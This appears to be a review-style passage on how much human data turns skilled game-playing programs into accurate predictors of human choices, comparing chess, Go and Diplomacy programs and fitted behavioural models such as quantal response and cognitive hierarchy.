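# How much human data turns strategic skill into accurate prediction of people

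## The question and how prediction of people is measured

Computer programs have played chess better than any human for about twenty years, but they are poor at predicting an ordinary player's next move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) gave several programs positions from online games and counted how often each program chose the move the person had played. The players had ratings between 1100 and 1900 on the site Lichess, where the average is 1525. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched 33 to 41% of their moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, reached 46% at best. Maia, a neural network of similar design that the researchers trained on human games, passed 52%, although it plays far weaker chess than Stockfish or Leela.

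Limiting how far ahead the strong chess program Stockfish could search made it easier to beat, but did not make its moves more like those of weak players. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of human players at almost every level.

A system can therefore be skilled at a game without accurately predicting the people who play it, and human data closes at least part of that gap. The open question is how much data that takes, and how the amount depends on the way a system uses it. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building capable systems without models of humans, so that they would be less able to manipulate or deceive people. Such proposals depend on how much data is needed. If a few thousand recorded choices can turn a strong strategist into a good predictor of people, then a human-data budget (a stated upper limit on the human behavioural data that may reach a system) would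 have to be very small to have any effect.

### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in any situation. It can describe people as well as programs. If 70% of club players take the pawn in a certain position and 30% retreat, those two numbers are the players' policy for that position.

In self-play, a system learns by playing copies of itself. Leela learned this way, so it is a human-blind system, meaning one trained without any record of human behaviour in its domain. Stockfish is not quite human-blind, because human experts wrote the rules that the tested version used to evaluate positions. Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as one person's games. A population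 model is a model of how a group acts, and an individual model is one adapted to a single person.

Some methods combine human data with search or self-play. They first learn a fixed policy from human data, the anchor policy, and then pull the search or the training towards it. To do so they need a measure of how far a policy has moved from the anchor, and the usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two policies p and q in the same situation it is

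D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · ln[ p(a) / q(a) ],

where the sum runs over the available actions a. It is zero when the policies are equal and positive otherwise.

In the position above, people choose the capture with probability 0.7 and the retreat with probability 0.3. If a self-play program gives the capture 0.99 and the retreat 0.01, the divergence with the human policy as p is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.99) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.01) = −0.24 + 1.02 = 0.78. The retreat term is large because people often play the retreat and the program almost never does. With the program's policy as p, the divergence is 0.34 − 0.03 = 0.31.

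The order matters because the first version penalises a policy for neglecting what people do, while the second penalises it for doing what people hardly ever do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a chess search that implicitly uses the first version, with the anchor as p. In the paper's algorithm for the board game Diplomacy, a player's objective is the expected reward minus λ times the second version, where λ sets the strength of the pull towards the anchor.

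### Accuracy, log loss and perplexity

The most common score in chess is move-matching accuracy, or top-1 accuracy, which is the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Later work mostly follows them, but test sets still differ enough that accuracies are safe to compare only within one test set. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports an average accuracy of 53.25% for Maia-2, a successor to Maia, while *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.0% for the same model on faster games. That gap is about as large as the improvement *Chessformer* reports for its own model, from a previous best of 55.9% to 57.1%.

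Accuracy also ignores every probability except the largest. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the person took, whether or not that probability was the largest. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a uniform guess among four moves. Lower is better for both. In the capture-or-retreat position, three models would score as follows.

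| Probability given to capture / retreat | Accuracy | Log loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 70% | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 70% | 1.39 | 4.01 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 (coin toss) | 50% | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The first two models have equal accuracy, since both give the capture the highest probability, but the overconfident one has a worse log loss than a coin toss. The difference between 1.39 and 0.61 is the KL divergence of 0.78 calculated above. In general, a model's expected log loss is the unavoidable loss due to variation in people's choices plus the model's divergence from the human policy.

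A third score, which *UniMaia* (2026) calls expected accuracy, averages the probability a model gives to the human's move, without taking logarithms. This score rewards overconfidence. In the example, the calibrated model gets 0.58 and the overconfident one gets 0.70.

Real models also show the difference between the measures. Tang and colleagues tested two versions of Maia, one trained on players rated around 1500 and the other on players rated around 1900. Their average accuracies were nearly the same, 51.4% and 51.3%, but their perplexities were 5.26 and 4.67. The two measures come from different test sets, so the comparison is only suggestive. Monroe and colleagues report a log loss of 1.387 for a small model with 55.4% accuracy. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, that is a perplexity of 4, or a typical probability of about 25% for the move played.

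Accuracy is least useful for measuring how well a model predicts mistakes. Blunders are seldom the most likely moves in their positions, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss nearly all of them. Log loss distinguishes a model that gives a blunder a 10% probability from one that gives it 1%. Some researchers also report whether the played move was among the model's first few choices. For players rated below 1100, the model in *Otter* (2026) ranked the played move in its top five in 86% of positions, which suggests that in many of its misses, the model and the player chose different plausible moves.

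### The noise ceiling

No model can reach 100% accuracy, because two players of equal rating can choose different moves in the same position, and so can one player on different days. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach given this variation. It is 70% in the capture-or-retreat position.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting whether a stock will rise from its past returns, and a dismal failure in predicting the motion of the Earth. Their remedy is to estimate the ceiling directly. Where many people have faced the same situation, a lookup table can record the most common choice in each one, and the error of that table on fresh data approximates the best achievable. They then define the completeness of a model as

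(naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

They applied this to people's first choices in simple games with three actions per player. In 359 games where no action was always inferior to another, random guessing was wrong 66% of the time and the lookup table 41%. A simple model of limited strategic reasoning was wrong 49% of the time, so it achieved 17 of the possible 25 percentage points of improvement over guessing, a completeness of 68%. The ceiling on accuracy varied even within this one kind of task. The table's error was 34% in another set of games and 27% in a set where one action was by far the best reply to an opponent choosing at random.

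The ceiling on accuracy also depends on the model's input. Monroe and colleagues found that a chess model's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4% when the seven previous positions were added to the current one. Although those positions add no information about the legal moves that matter here, they do contain information about the player. Including the player's identity could raise the ceiling further.

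Nobody can build the lookup table for most chess positions, because positions rarely recur after the opening. Tang and colleagues say only that the ceiling is "far below 100%". Monroe and colleagues infer from their results that accuracy seems to level off near 50% for weak and middling players, however good the model, while larger models keep getting better at predicting strong players. They argue that weak play is simple but inconsistent, while strong play is consistent but hard to work out. This is plausible, but several models could also level off at the same point because they all lack something, so the plateau is weaker evidence than a measured ceiling.

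A score of 55% in chess is close to the best that anyone has achieved, allowing for differences between test sets. A typical position offers 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most about 5% of the time. The best self-play engine in the 2020 tests reached 46%, and the highest overall figure Monroe and colleagues report for any model is 57.1%.

When the same people answer many questions, researchers can estimate upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) does this for judgments of faces. Predicting each participant from the average of everyone gives an upper bound, since that average includes the participant's own answers. Predicting from the average of everyone else gives a lower bound. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues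 (2026) studied four common methods for brain recordings and found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings. If behavioural estimates are also too low, a model that appears to have reached the ceiling may still have room to improve.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots prediction accuracy or error against the amount of human data used. A common form is

error(n) = floor + a · n^(−b),

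where n is the amount of data, the floor is the error that remains with unlimited data, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how fast it falls. Suppose the floor is 0.40, a is 4 and b is 0.5. Then 100 records give an error of 0.80, 10,000 give 0.44, and a million give 0.404. With b at 0.5, halving the part of the error above the floor takes four times as much data. With b at 0.25 it takes sixteen times as much.

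The floor can never be lower than the error left at the noise ceiling, but it can be higher if the model is of a kind that cannot represent what people do.

There are theoretical reasons to expect this shape. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that in models of fixed dimension the error typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives a power law for the case where a few situations are common and very many are rare. The common ones are soon covered, and after that most new records repeat something already seen. The power law is not universal, though. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) finds that a power law with a floor often fits well, but cites work in which an exponential fit 64 curves best and the power law only 13.

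A system has usually had some earlier training, which may have come from self-play, artificial data or text. This training could change the curve in several ways.

- It could lower the starting error. If earlier training is worth 900 human records, the error at 100 records drops from 0.80 to about 0.53. At 10,000 records the benefit is only 0.002.
- It could steepen the slope. With b at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the system gets to an error of 0.44 with about 2,150 records instead of 10,000.
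- It could lower the floor, by supplying knowledge that the model could not have extracted from any amount of the human data. Only this gain survives with unlimited data.

When human data is limited, the lower starting error may matter most. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that pretraining image classifiers on a large image collection greatly reduced their dependence on new data. It gave a strong advantage with small training sets, though that advantage might disappear with enough data. This shows that such an effect is possible, but image labels are not human choices, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for predicting people. Hoiem and colleagues also found that the fitted values of the floor, a and b are individually unstable. The estimated floor varied widely when they refitted a curve to slightly different measurements,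 so a floor estimated from four or five points deserves little trust.

### Units of human data

Chess researchers measure data in games or moves, and one can be converted to the other fairly well. Each of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's test sets had 10,000 games, which yielded about 500,000 positions, and the 169 million games on which Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 yielded 9.1 billion, so a game provides roughly 50 usable moves. But the 50 moves in one game come from two people pursuing connected plans, so they reveal less about players in general than 50 moves from 50 different games. The count also depends on whether it is made before or after the data is processed. Tang and colleagues elsewhere give a figure of almost a billion games for Maia-2, apparently counted before filtering and balancing.

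Laboratory studies measure human data in participants and choices. One dataset that Fudenberg and colleagues used contains 8,906 valuations by 179 students of the same 50 two-outcome lotteries. Another contains 23,137 choices across 486 games. Valuations of those 50 lotteries by another thousand students would make the average valuations more precise, but would not show how anyone values a lottery with three outcomes. Driving research measures data in hours, and an hour on an empty motorway contains far fewer decisions than an hour in city traffic.

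Some choices carry more information than others. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and a choice among 20 chess moves carries up to 4.3 bits, though a forced recapture carries almost none. The amount of human data therefore means little without the number of people who produced it and the number of different situations they faced.

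## How well systems with no human data predict people

Strong chess and Go programs trained without human games match between a third and just under half of human moves. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, researchers have tested only one such program, and it matched 29% of human orders. These results are much better than guessing, but models trained on human games are clearly more accurate.

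### Chess and Go programs

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted players into nine rating bands, each 100 points wide, starting at 1100. They used only games between players in the same band and left out the very fastest games. They tested 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to search depths of 1 to 15, and eight versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play training.

The table lists ten of these versions, with each one's highest accuracy and the band where it occurred. Leela's ratings use the program's own scale and do not correspond to Lichess ratings.

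| Program | Highest accuracy | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

Every Stockfish version, even the weakest, predicted the strongest players best. The depth-15 version matched the moves of 1900-rated players 5 percentage points more often than those of 1100-rated players. Accuracy fell between depth 1 and depth 5 and then recovered. It was almost the same at depths 11, 13 and 15, although those versions differ a good deal in strength.

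Leela's accuracy rose with strength, by about 20 percentage points from the weakest version in the table to the strongest, and all of that gain came from self-play. But each version predicted players in all the rating bands about equally well. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

The starting point of the learning curve therefore depends on the system's skill. The most favourable figure, 46%, comes from the strongest Leela predicting the strongest players. In the same band, the version of Maia trained on players of that level reached 52.9%. If random guessing scores 5%, Leela gains 41 of the 48 percentage points between guessing and Maia, a completeness of about 86% when Maia's accuracy is used in place of the unknown ceiling.

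This probably overstates how well Leela predicts people. Later models predict people better than Maia does, so the best achievable accuracy is higher than Maia's. The test also measured only accuracy, which does not penalise overconfidence.

Jacob and colleagues ran a similar test in Go with KataGo, a leading open-source program that learns by self-play. Three of its networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of human moves. A network they trained on professional games matched 57.8%. The gap of about 15 points is twice the gap in chess, even though professionals make far fewer errors than the average Lichess player.

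### Why skill alone does much better than chance

Many chess positions have only one sensible move, and a competent person and a strong program will both find it. If a player's queen has just been captured and the player can recapture, a program needs no human data to predict that the player will.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how obvious the best move was by how much better its winning chances were than the second-best move's, according to Stockfish. Leela and Maia both became more accurate as this difference grew.

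A hypothetical example shows how much obvious moves can raise a program's accuracy. Suppose 40% of positions have an obvious move, which the program always chooses and people play 85% of the time. In the other 60%, several moves are reasonable, and the program matches the person's choice only 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 46%, the same as Leela's best result. Nearly three quarters of its correct predictions come from the obvious positions, and it would predict people poorly when several moves are reasonable.

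Maia's lead over Leela was about the same at every level of obviousness, so human data helped even in the more obvious positions. Where only one move is good, the lead can't come from predicting which good move people prefer. Either Maia must have learned when people overlook the good move, or Leela must make mistakes itself. The second explanation is less likely for the strongest versions of Leela.

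### Human errors

A strong program is designed to avoid bad moves, so it will usually fail to predict one that a person plays. All the models in the chess tests were less accurate when the person's move was worse. Human data can help predict these errors only if they follow a pattern.

The CSSLab, the University of Toronto research group that developed Maia, argues that many errors follow a pattern. If weak players only mixed good moves with random blunders, a model could not capture the style of 1100-rated players in particular, but Maia does. Even when a player makes a gross error, such as leaving the queen to be captured for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time, which is surprisingly high given that a typical blunder is an unlikely move.

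Weakening a chess program does not make it err the way people do. One research group describes depth-limited Stockfish as ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added. A program that searches only one move ahead misses everything beyond that move, while a person may see a familiar five-move combination and overlook a simple threat on the other side of the board.

Errors can't be the whole explanation. Players rated 1900 make far fewer errors than players rated 1100, but Stockfish predicted their moves only 5 points better. The programs also disagree with each other. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Leela 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move in only 47% of positions, about as often as Leela agreed with people. Both programs are very strong, so much of their disagreement is probably over moves of nearly equal value, and skill does not determine which of those a player will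 choose.

### Human conventions

In chess, a player who chooses an unusual but equally good move loses nothing. But in games that require cooperation, the value of a choice can depend on whether other players expect it. A convention is a shared choice of one arrangement when others would also work if everyone followed them.

Diplomacy has many such choices. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to control 18 of the 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can support another unit's move, but only if the support order matches the move exactly. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so two players who want to attack a third have to guess which unit will attack, which will support it, and where. Several arrangements may be equally good, but they all fail if the two players expect different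 ones.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA for this game entirely by self-play, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. On each turn, a network proposes a set of candidate actions, and a search adds promising variations. The program then approximates a Nash equilibrium among these actions, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It plays its part of that equilibrium and trains its networks on the result.

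The researchers first tried DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. Five leading human players, including the top-ranked one on a popular Diplomacy site, played 26 games against it. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It needed no knowledge of human habits. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria have the same value, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that value against any opponent. DORA only approximates such a policy, and a program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of its games against DORA, but the human players did not find those weaknesses.

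This guarantee does not hold with seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of a program against six copies of another, so a program as good as its opponents would score about 14.3%. One of the opponents, SearchBot, is an earlier program that combines search with networks trained on human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
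| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did somewhat worse than average among six SearchBots, while SearchBot did very badly among six DORAs. That alone might only mean that DORA plays better. The two runs of DORA are stronger evidence that conventions matter. They differed only in their random starting conditions, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Apparently each run had settled on its own way of playing, and the rules don't favour either way over how people play.

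Jacob and colleagues later measured how well DORA predicts people. In 226 human games, the order it rated most probable for a unit matched the person's order 29.1% of the time. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time, or somewhat more because some units have few options. The 29.1% figure is not comparable with the ones for chess, because the highest achievable accuracy is unknown and good players often vary their orders to stay unpredictable.

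Predicting errors and predicting conventions probably require different amounts of human data. A system might work out some errors from the game itself, since people are more likely to miss what is hard to see. It cannot work out an arbitrary convention this way, however skilled it is, but it may need very little data to learn one. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human convention and not one it found in self-play. Watching the stop for a few minutes would be enough to learn most of that convention. Diplomacy is harder because a player may need a different convention for each of many situations, and recorded games cover only some of them.

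### Human data that later training erases

Starting training with human data does not guarantee that the finished system predicts people well. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second program, HumanDNVI-NPU, starting from networks that had already learned from human games. During self-play, a frozen copy of the original human-trained network proposed all the candidate actions. The program played very well, scoring 36.3% against six SearchBots. But Jacob and colleagues found that its predictions matched only 37.8% of human orders, less than 9 percentage points more than DORA's.

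This is because self-play rewards a program for beating copies of itself, and nothing in this program's objective penalised it for moving away from human play. Training pushed it to drop human habits whenever it could gain by doing so. Its conventions could also drift, because all the copies changed together and a new convention worked as well among them as the old one.

In Bakhtin and colleagues' experiments, HumanDNVI-NPU's score against six copies of DipNet, a network that imitates human players, fell from 45.6% after 50,000 training updates to 35.9% after 300,000. A version that could also update the proposals had fallen to 25.3% by then, close to DORA's 22.8%. These scores measure how well the programs played rather than how well they predicted people, but they suggest that longer self-play removes more of what a program has learned from people.

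An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. In 2019, Paquette and colleagues took a network that imitated human Diplomacy players and trained it further by self-play. Jacob and colleagues report that cooperation broke down. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) adds that the retrained network was stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated people.

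Search can also make a network worse at predicting people, without any further training. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 236,000 human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The network matched 63.6% of human moves. They then used it to simulate how the game would continue after each possible move, and chose the move with the highest expected score. Accuracy fell to 25.3%, even though the simulations themselves imitated human play.

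## Fitting a few parameters of imperfect choice

The way to add the least human data is to keep a strong program's estimates of what each action is worth and fit a formula for how imperfectly people choose among the actions. The formula usually has one to five adjustable parameters, and a few hundred recorded choices can be enough to fit them closely. Beyond that, more data doesn't make the predictions more accurate, because the formula only roughly describes how people choose.

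Economists have studied these formulas mostly in matrix games, in which two players each choose one action at the same time and a table gives their payoffs. One small game is enough to compare the main models. Each cell lists the row player's payoff in points, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Down | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The column player always earns one point more from Left than from Right. A row player who expects Left should choose Down, which earns one point instead of none, so the only Nash equilibrium is Down and Left. But Up is tempting to anyone who has not thought about the column player's payoffs, because against an opponent who chose at random it would earn two points on average and Down would earn only one.

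### Noisy choice

The logit rule makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a) = exp(λ · value(a)) / Σ exp(λ · value(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number λ is the precision of the player's choices. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player almost always picks the best one. With two actions, only the difference d between their values matters, and the better action has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λd)). If λ and d are both 1, that is 73%. The rule implies that people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. It is also a special case of the anchored search described in a later section, with uniformly random play as the anchor.

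A strategist that knows only the equilibrium and applies this rule with λ = 1 predicts that the column player chooses Left 73% of the time and the row player chooses Down 73% of the time. These predictions are inconsistent, because if the column player chooses Right 27% of the time, Up earns 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 points on average, slightly more than Down.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) removed this inconsistency. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the logit rule, using values that account for the other player's noise. Normally we have to solve for both players' probabilities together. Here the column player's choice does not depend on the row player's, so we can calculate the column player's probabilities first and then the row player's, which gives 73% Left and 52% Up. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always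 exists and that its logit version approaches Nash equilibria as the noise disappears. They also fitted λ to data from various experiments.

### Limited steps of reasoning

In level-k models, people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1. In the example, every column player above level 0 chooses Left, while row players choose Up at level 1 and Down at level 2. If 20% of people are at level 0, 50% at level 1 and 30% at level 2, the model predicts 60% Up and 90% Left. The usual version also has an error rate for each level above 0, which makes four fitted numbers.

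Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, reduced this to one number, τ, the average number of reasoning steps. In their model, people at each level reply to a mixture of all the lower levels, whose relative sizes they know. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!.

With τ = 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 row player believes that 40% of opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, and so expects Right 20% of the time. Up is then worth 0.8 points, which is less than Down, so the player chooses Down. Everyone at a higher level does too, so the prediction is that 45% of row players choose Up. With τ = 0.73, level-2 players expect more of their opponents to choose at random, so they choose Up and the prediction rises to 75%.

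Quantal level-k combines limited reasoning with the logit rule. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, use a five-parameter version taken from a 1994 model by Stahl and Wilson. The parameters are the shares of level-1 and level-2 players, the precision of each of those levels, and the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players, which may be wrong. If all three precisions are 1, a level-1 row player in the example chooses Up 73% of the time and a level-2 row player 52%.

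| Model | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0% | 100% |
| Logit rule on equilibrium values, λ = 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 52% | 73% |
| Level-k, shares 20/50/30, no errors | 60% | 90% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 45% | 89% |
| Quantal level-k, shares 20/50/30, all λ = 1 | 62% | 68% |

### How many choices the fit needs

A choice between two actions whose values differ by d provides statistical information about λ equal to d² · p · (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better action. With d = 1 and a true λ of 1, this is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. The standard error of the estimate after n such choices is about 1/√(0.197n).

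A small error in λ raises the expected log loss by about half the information times the squared error. The average squared error is 1/(n × information), so the information cancels and the average increase in log loss is about 1/(2n). With k parameters it is about k/(2n). These increases are in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

| Choices | Standard error of λ | Prediction for λ one standard error either way | Average extra log loss |
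|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 62–82% | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 68–77% | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 71–75% | 0.001 |

In this example, predicting by coin toss gives a log loss of 0.693, and a model with the correct λ gives 0.582. Fitting λ to 20 choices gives about three quarters of that improvement on average, and fitting it to 100 choices gives about 95%.

The number of choices needed depends on the questions people face. If the actions differ by 2.4 points instead of 1, each choice carries more than twice as much information. If they differ by 10 points, nearly everyone chooses the better action, and each choice carries about one fortieth as much information as it does at 1 point. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent and that one λ describes everyone. Twenty choices by one person would provide a good deal of information about that person's λ but little about how much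 λ varies in the population.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

The k/(2n) formula holds only if the model has the right form. Suppose people in the example game follow the level-k mixture above, so that 60% choose Up and 90% choose Left, but a researcher fits a quantal response equilibrium to equal numbers of choices from both roles. Predicting close to 90% Left requires a high λ, which also makes row players in the model confident that their opponents will choose Left and so lowers the predicted share of Up. The best fit is a λ of about 1.2, which predicts roughly 47% Up and 78% Left.

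With unlimited data, this model still loses 0.044 nats per choice compared with the truth. The loss from estimation error falls to that level after only about 11 choices and to 0.001 nats by 500, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the model's wrong formula.

Loosening the formula may leave it unable to predict anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that without further assumptions about the distribution of players' errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any matrix game. Its predictions come from the added assumptions, such as the logit shape and a single λ for many games.

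### What the fits achieve in laboratory games

Camerer and colleagues describe an experimental game that resembles the example with the roles reversed. One action was best for the row player whatever the column player did, and column players had to notice this to find their own best reply. Nash equilibrium predicts that no column player will choose their other action, but 36% did. The cognitive hierarchy model predicted 45%. It did less well on the row players, predicting that 82% would choose the dominant action when 92% did.

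The researchers also fitted τ to 24 datasets from the beauty contest game. In this game, people choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, usually two thirds. With that fraction, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero, yet group averages are typically between 20 and 35. The estimates of τ ranged from 0 to 4.9 and were typically around 1.3 to 1.6. The estimate was 1.0 for company chief executives, 3.0 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. A value fitted to one group can therefore be badly wrong for another, although about half the samples were compatible with a τ of 1.5.

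In 60 other games the median estimate of τ was 1.55, and half the estimates fell between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggested 1.5 as a reasonable value for new games. The model failed badly in three games where people often chose the equilibrium action, which no number of reasoning steps leads to. The best fit in those games was τ = 0, meaning everyone chooses at random.

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the models more strictly. They pooled ten earlier experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 games, and repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it on the rest. The score was the probability the model gave to people's actual choices, which is equivalent to log loss. Quantal level-k was the best of the existing models on the pooled data. Models with only noisy choice beat models with only limited reasoning on five of the datasets and lost to them on five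 others, which suggests that a model needs both.

They then tested many variations and recommended a two-parameter quantal version of the cognitive hierarchy model. It predicted held-out games better than the five-parameter quantal level-k model. If each held-out tenth of the data had about 1,386 choices, the two-parameter model's advantage over random guessing was roughly 0.18 nats per choice. The most accurate variation had seven parameters and gained only about 0.005 nats more.

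Some of the larger models overfitted. One with eight parameters ranked fifth on the data used for fitting but fourteenth on new games. According to the k/(2n) formula, fitting eight parameters to about 12,500 choices should add a negligible 0.0003 nats to the loss. The model probably overfitted anyway because people depart from it differently in each game, so the number of games limits the fit more than the number of choices.

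For the cognitive hierarchy model without noise, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated τ at between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the value Camerer and colleagues recommend. In the example game, that is the difference between predicting 75% Up and 45% Up. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added the logit rule, their estimate rose to 1.12. A model with no other source of error can fit odd choices only by including more level-0 players, who choose at random, and this lowers τ. The fitted τ therefore depends on how the model treats error as well as on how far people think ahead.

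### A neural network as a test of the formulas

The experiments above used few games, so they could not show how much the formulas miss. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 different games against changing opponents and received no feedback between games, so they had little chance to learn. The team trained a neural network on 80% of the games to predict how many people would choose each action, and compared it with fitted formulas. Some formulas included risk aversion, which Fudenberg and Liang had earlier used to predict first choices in games.

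The completeness scores below treat random guessing as 0% and the network as 100%.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with logit noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with logit noise, risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| The same, with both noise levels varying by game | 96% |
| Neural network | 100% |

Three fitted numbers, in the 86% model, therefore capture most of what the network learned from about 75,000 choices. The remaining difference is still substantial. The formula's predictions were typically off by about 13 percentage points, and the network's by about 9. Part of both errors is unavoidable, since each game had only about 39 choices and the observed percentages are themselves uncertain. If this sampling noise accounts for about 7 points, as the spread of the data suggests, the typical error against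 the true percentages is about 12 points for the formula and 5 or 6 for the network. (Errors of this kind combine as squares, so they can't simply be subtracted.)

The simple formula uses a single λ, which assumes that people are equally precise in every game, but they are noisier in complicated ones. The 96% model uses a small network to set the noise levels for each game from its payoffs and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that noise was higher when payoffs were unequal between the players or varied widely, and lower when one equilibrium was best for both. A complexity index built from such features explained about a third of the variation in noise. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on this index, though the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

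The study compared the models at only one dataset size, so it does not show how many choices the network needs before it overtakes the formulas. The sample-size calculation suggests that the three-parameter model would be close to its final accuracy after a few hundred choices, if they came from varied games. Nearly all of the remaining data went into learning how people's choices differ from that model's predictions.

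### Transfer to new settings

Camerer and colleagues tested whether a fitted formula works outside the experiment that supplied the data. They estimated τ on four groups of games and used it to predict choices in the fifth. The table gives the average squared difference between predicted and observed shares.

| Games | τ fitted on the same games | τ fitted on the other groups | Nash equilibrium |
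|---|---|---|---|
| 12 matrix games | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.088 |
| 8 matrix games | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.204 |
| 13 matrix games | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.137 |
| 22 games with mixed equilibria | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| 5 market-entry games | 0.0005 | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |

They concluded that the model loses only a little accuracy when applied to other games. That is a fair description of the results for two of the five groups. In two others, the squared error more than doubled, though it stayed far below that of Nash equilibrium. In the market-entry games, where players decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, using τ from other games removed almost all of the model's advantage over Nash equilibrium.

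Flexible models may transfer less well to new domains. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) studied predictions of the sure amount of money that people consider as good as a given lottery. Machine-learning models beat standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as one group of subjects or one class of lotteries, but the economic models did better at predicting a new domain. These decisions involved no opponent, so the result may not carry over to games.

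Zhu and colleagues' second experiment was an easier test, because the new games came from the same generator and the new participants from the same recruitment site. The 86% formula, fitted to the first experiment, was slightly more accurate on the new games than on that experiment's held-out games. This is consistent with the view that a small model fails to transfer mainly when the people or the type of game change.

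### Chess players and engine evaluations

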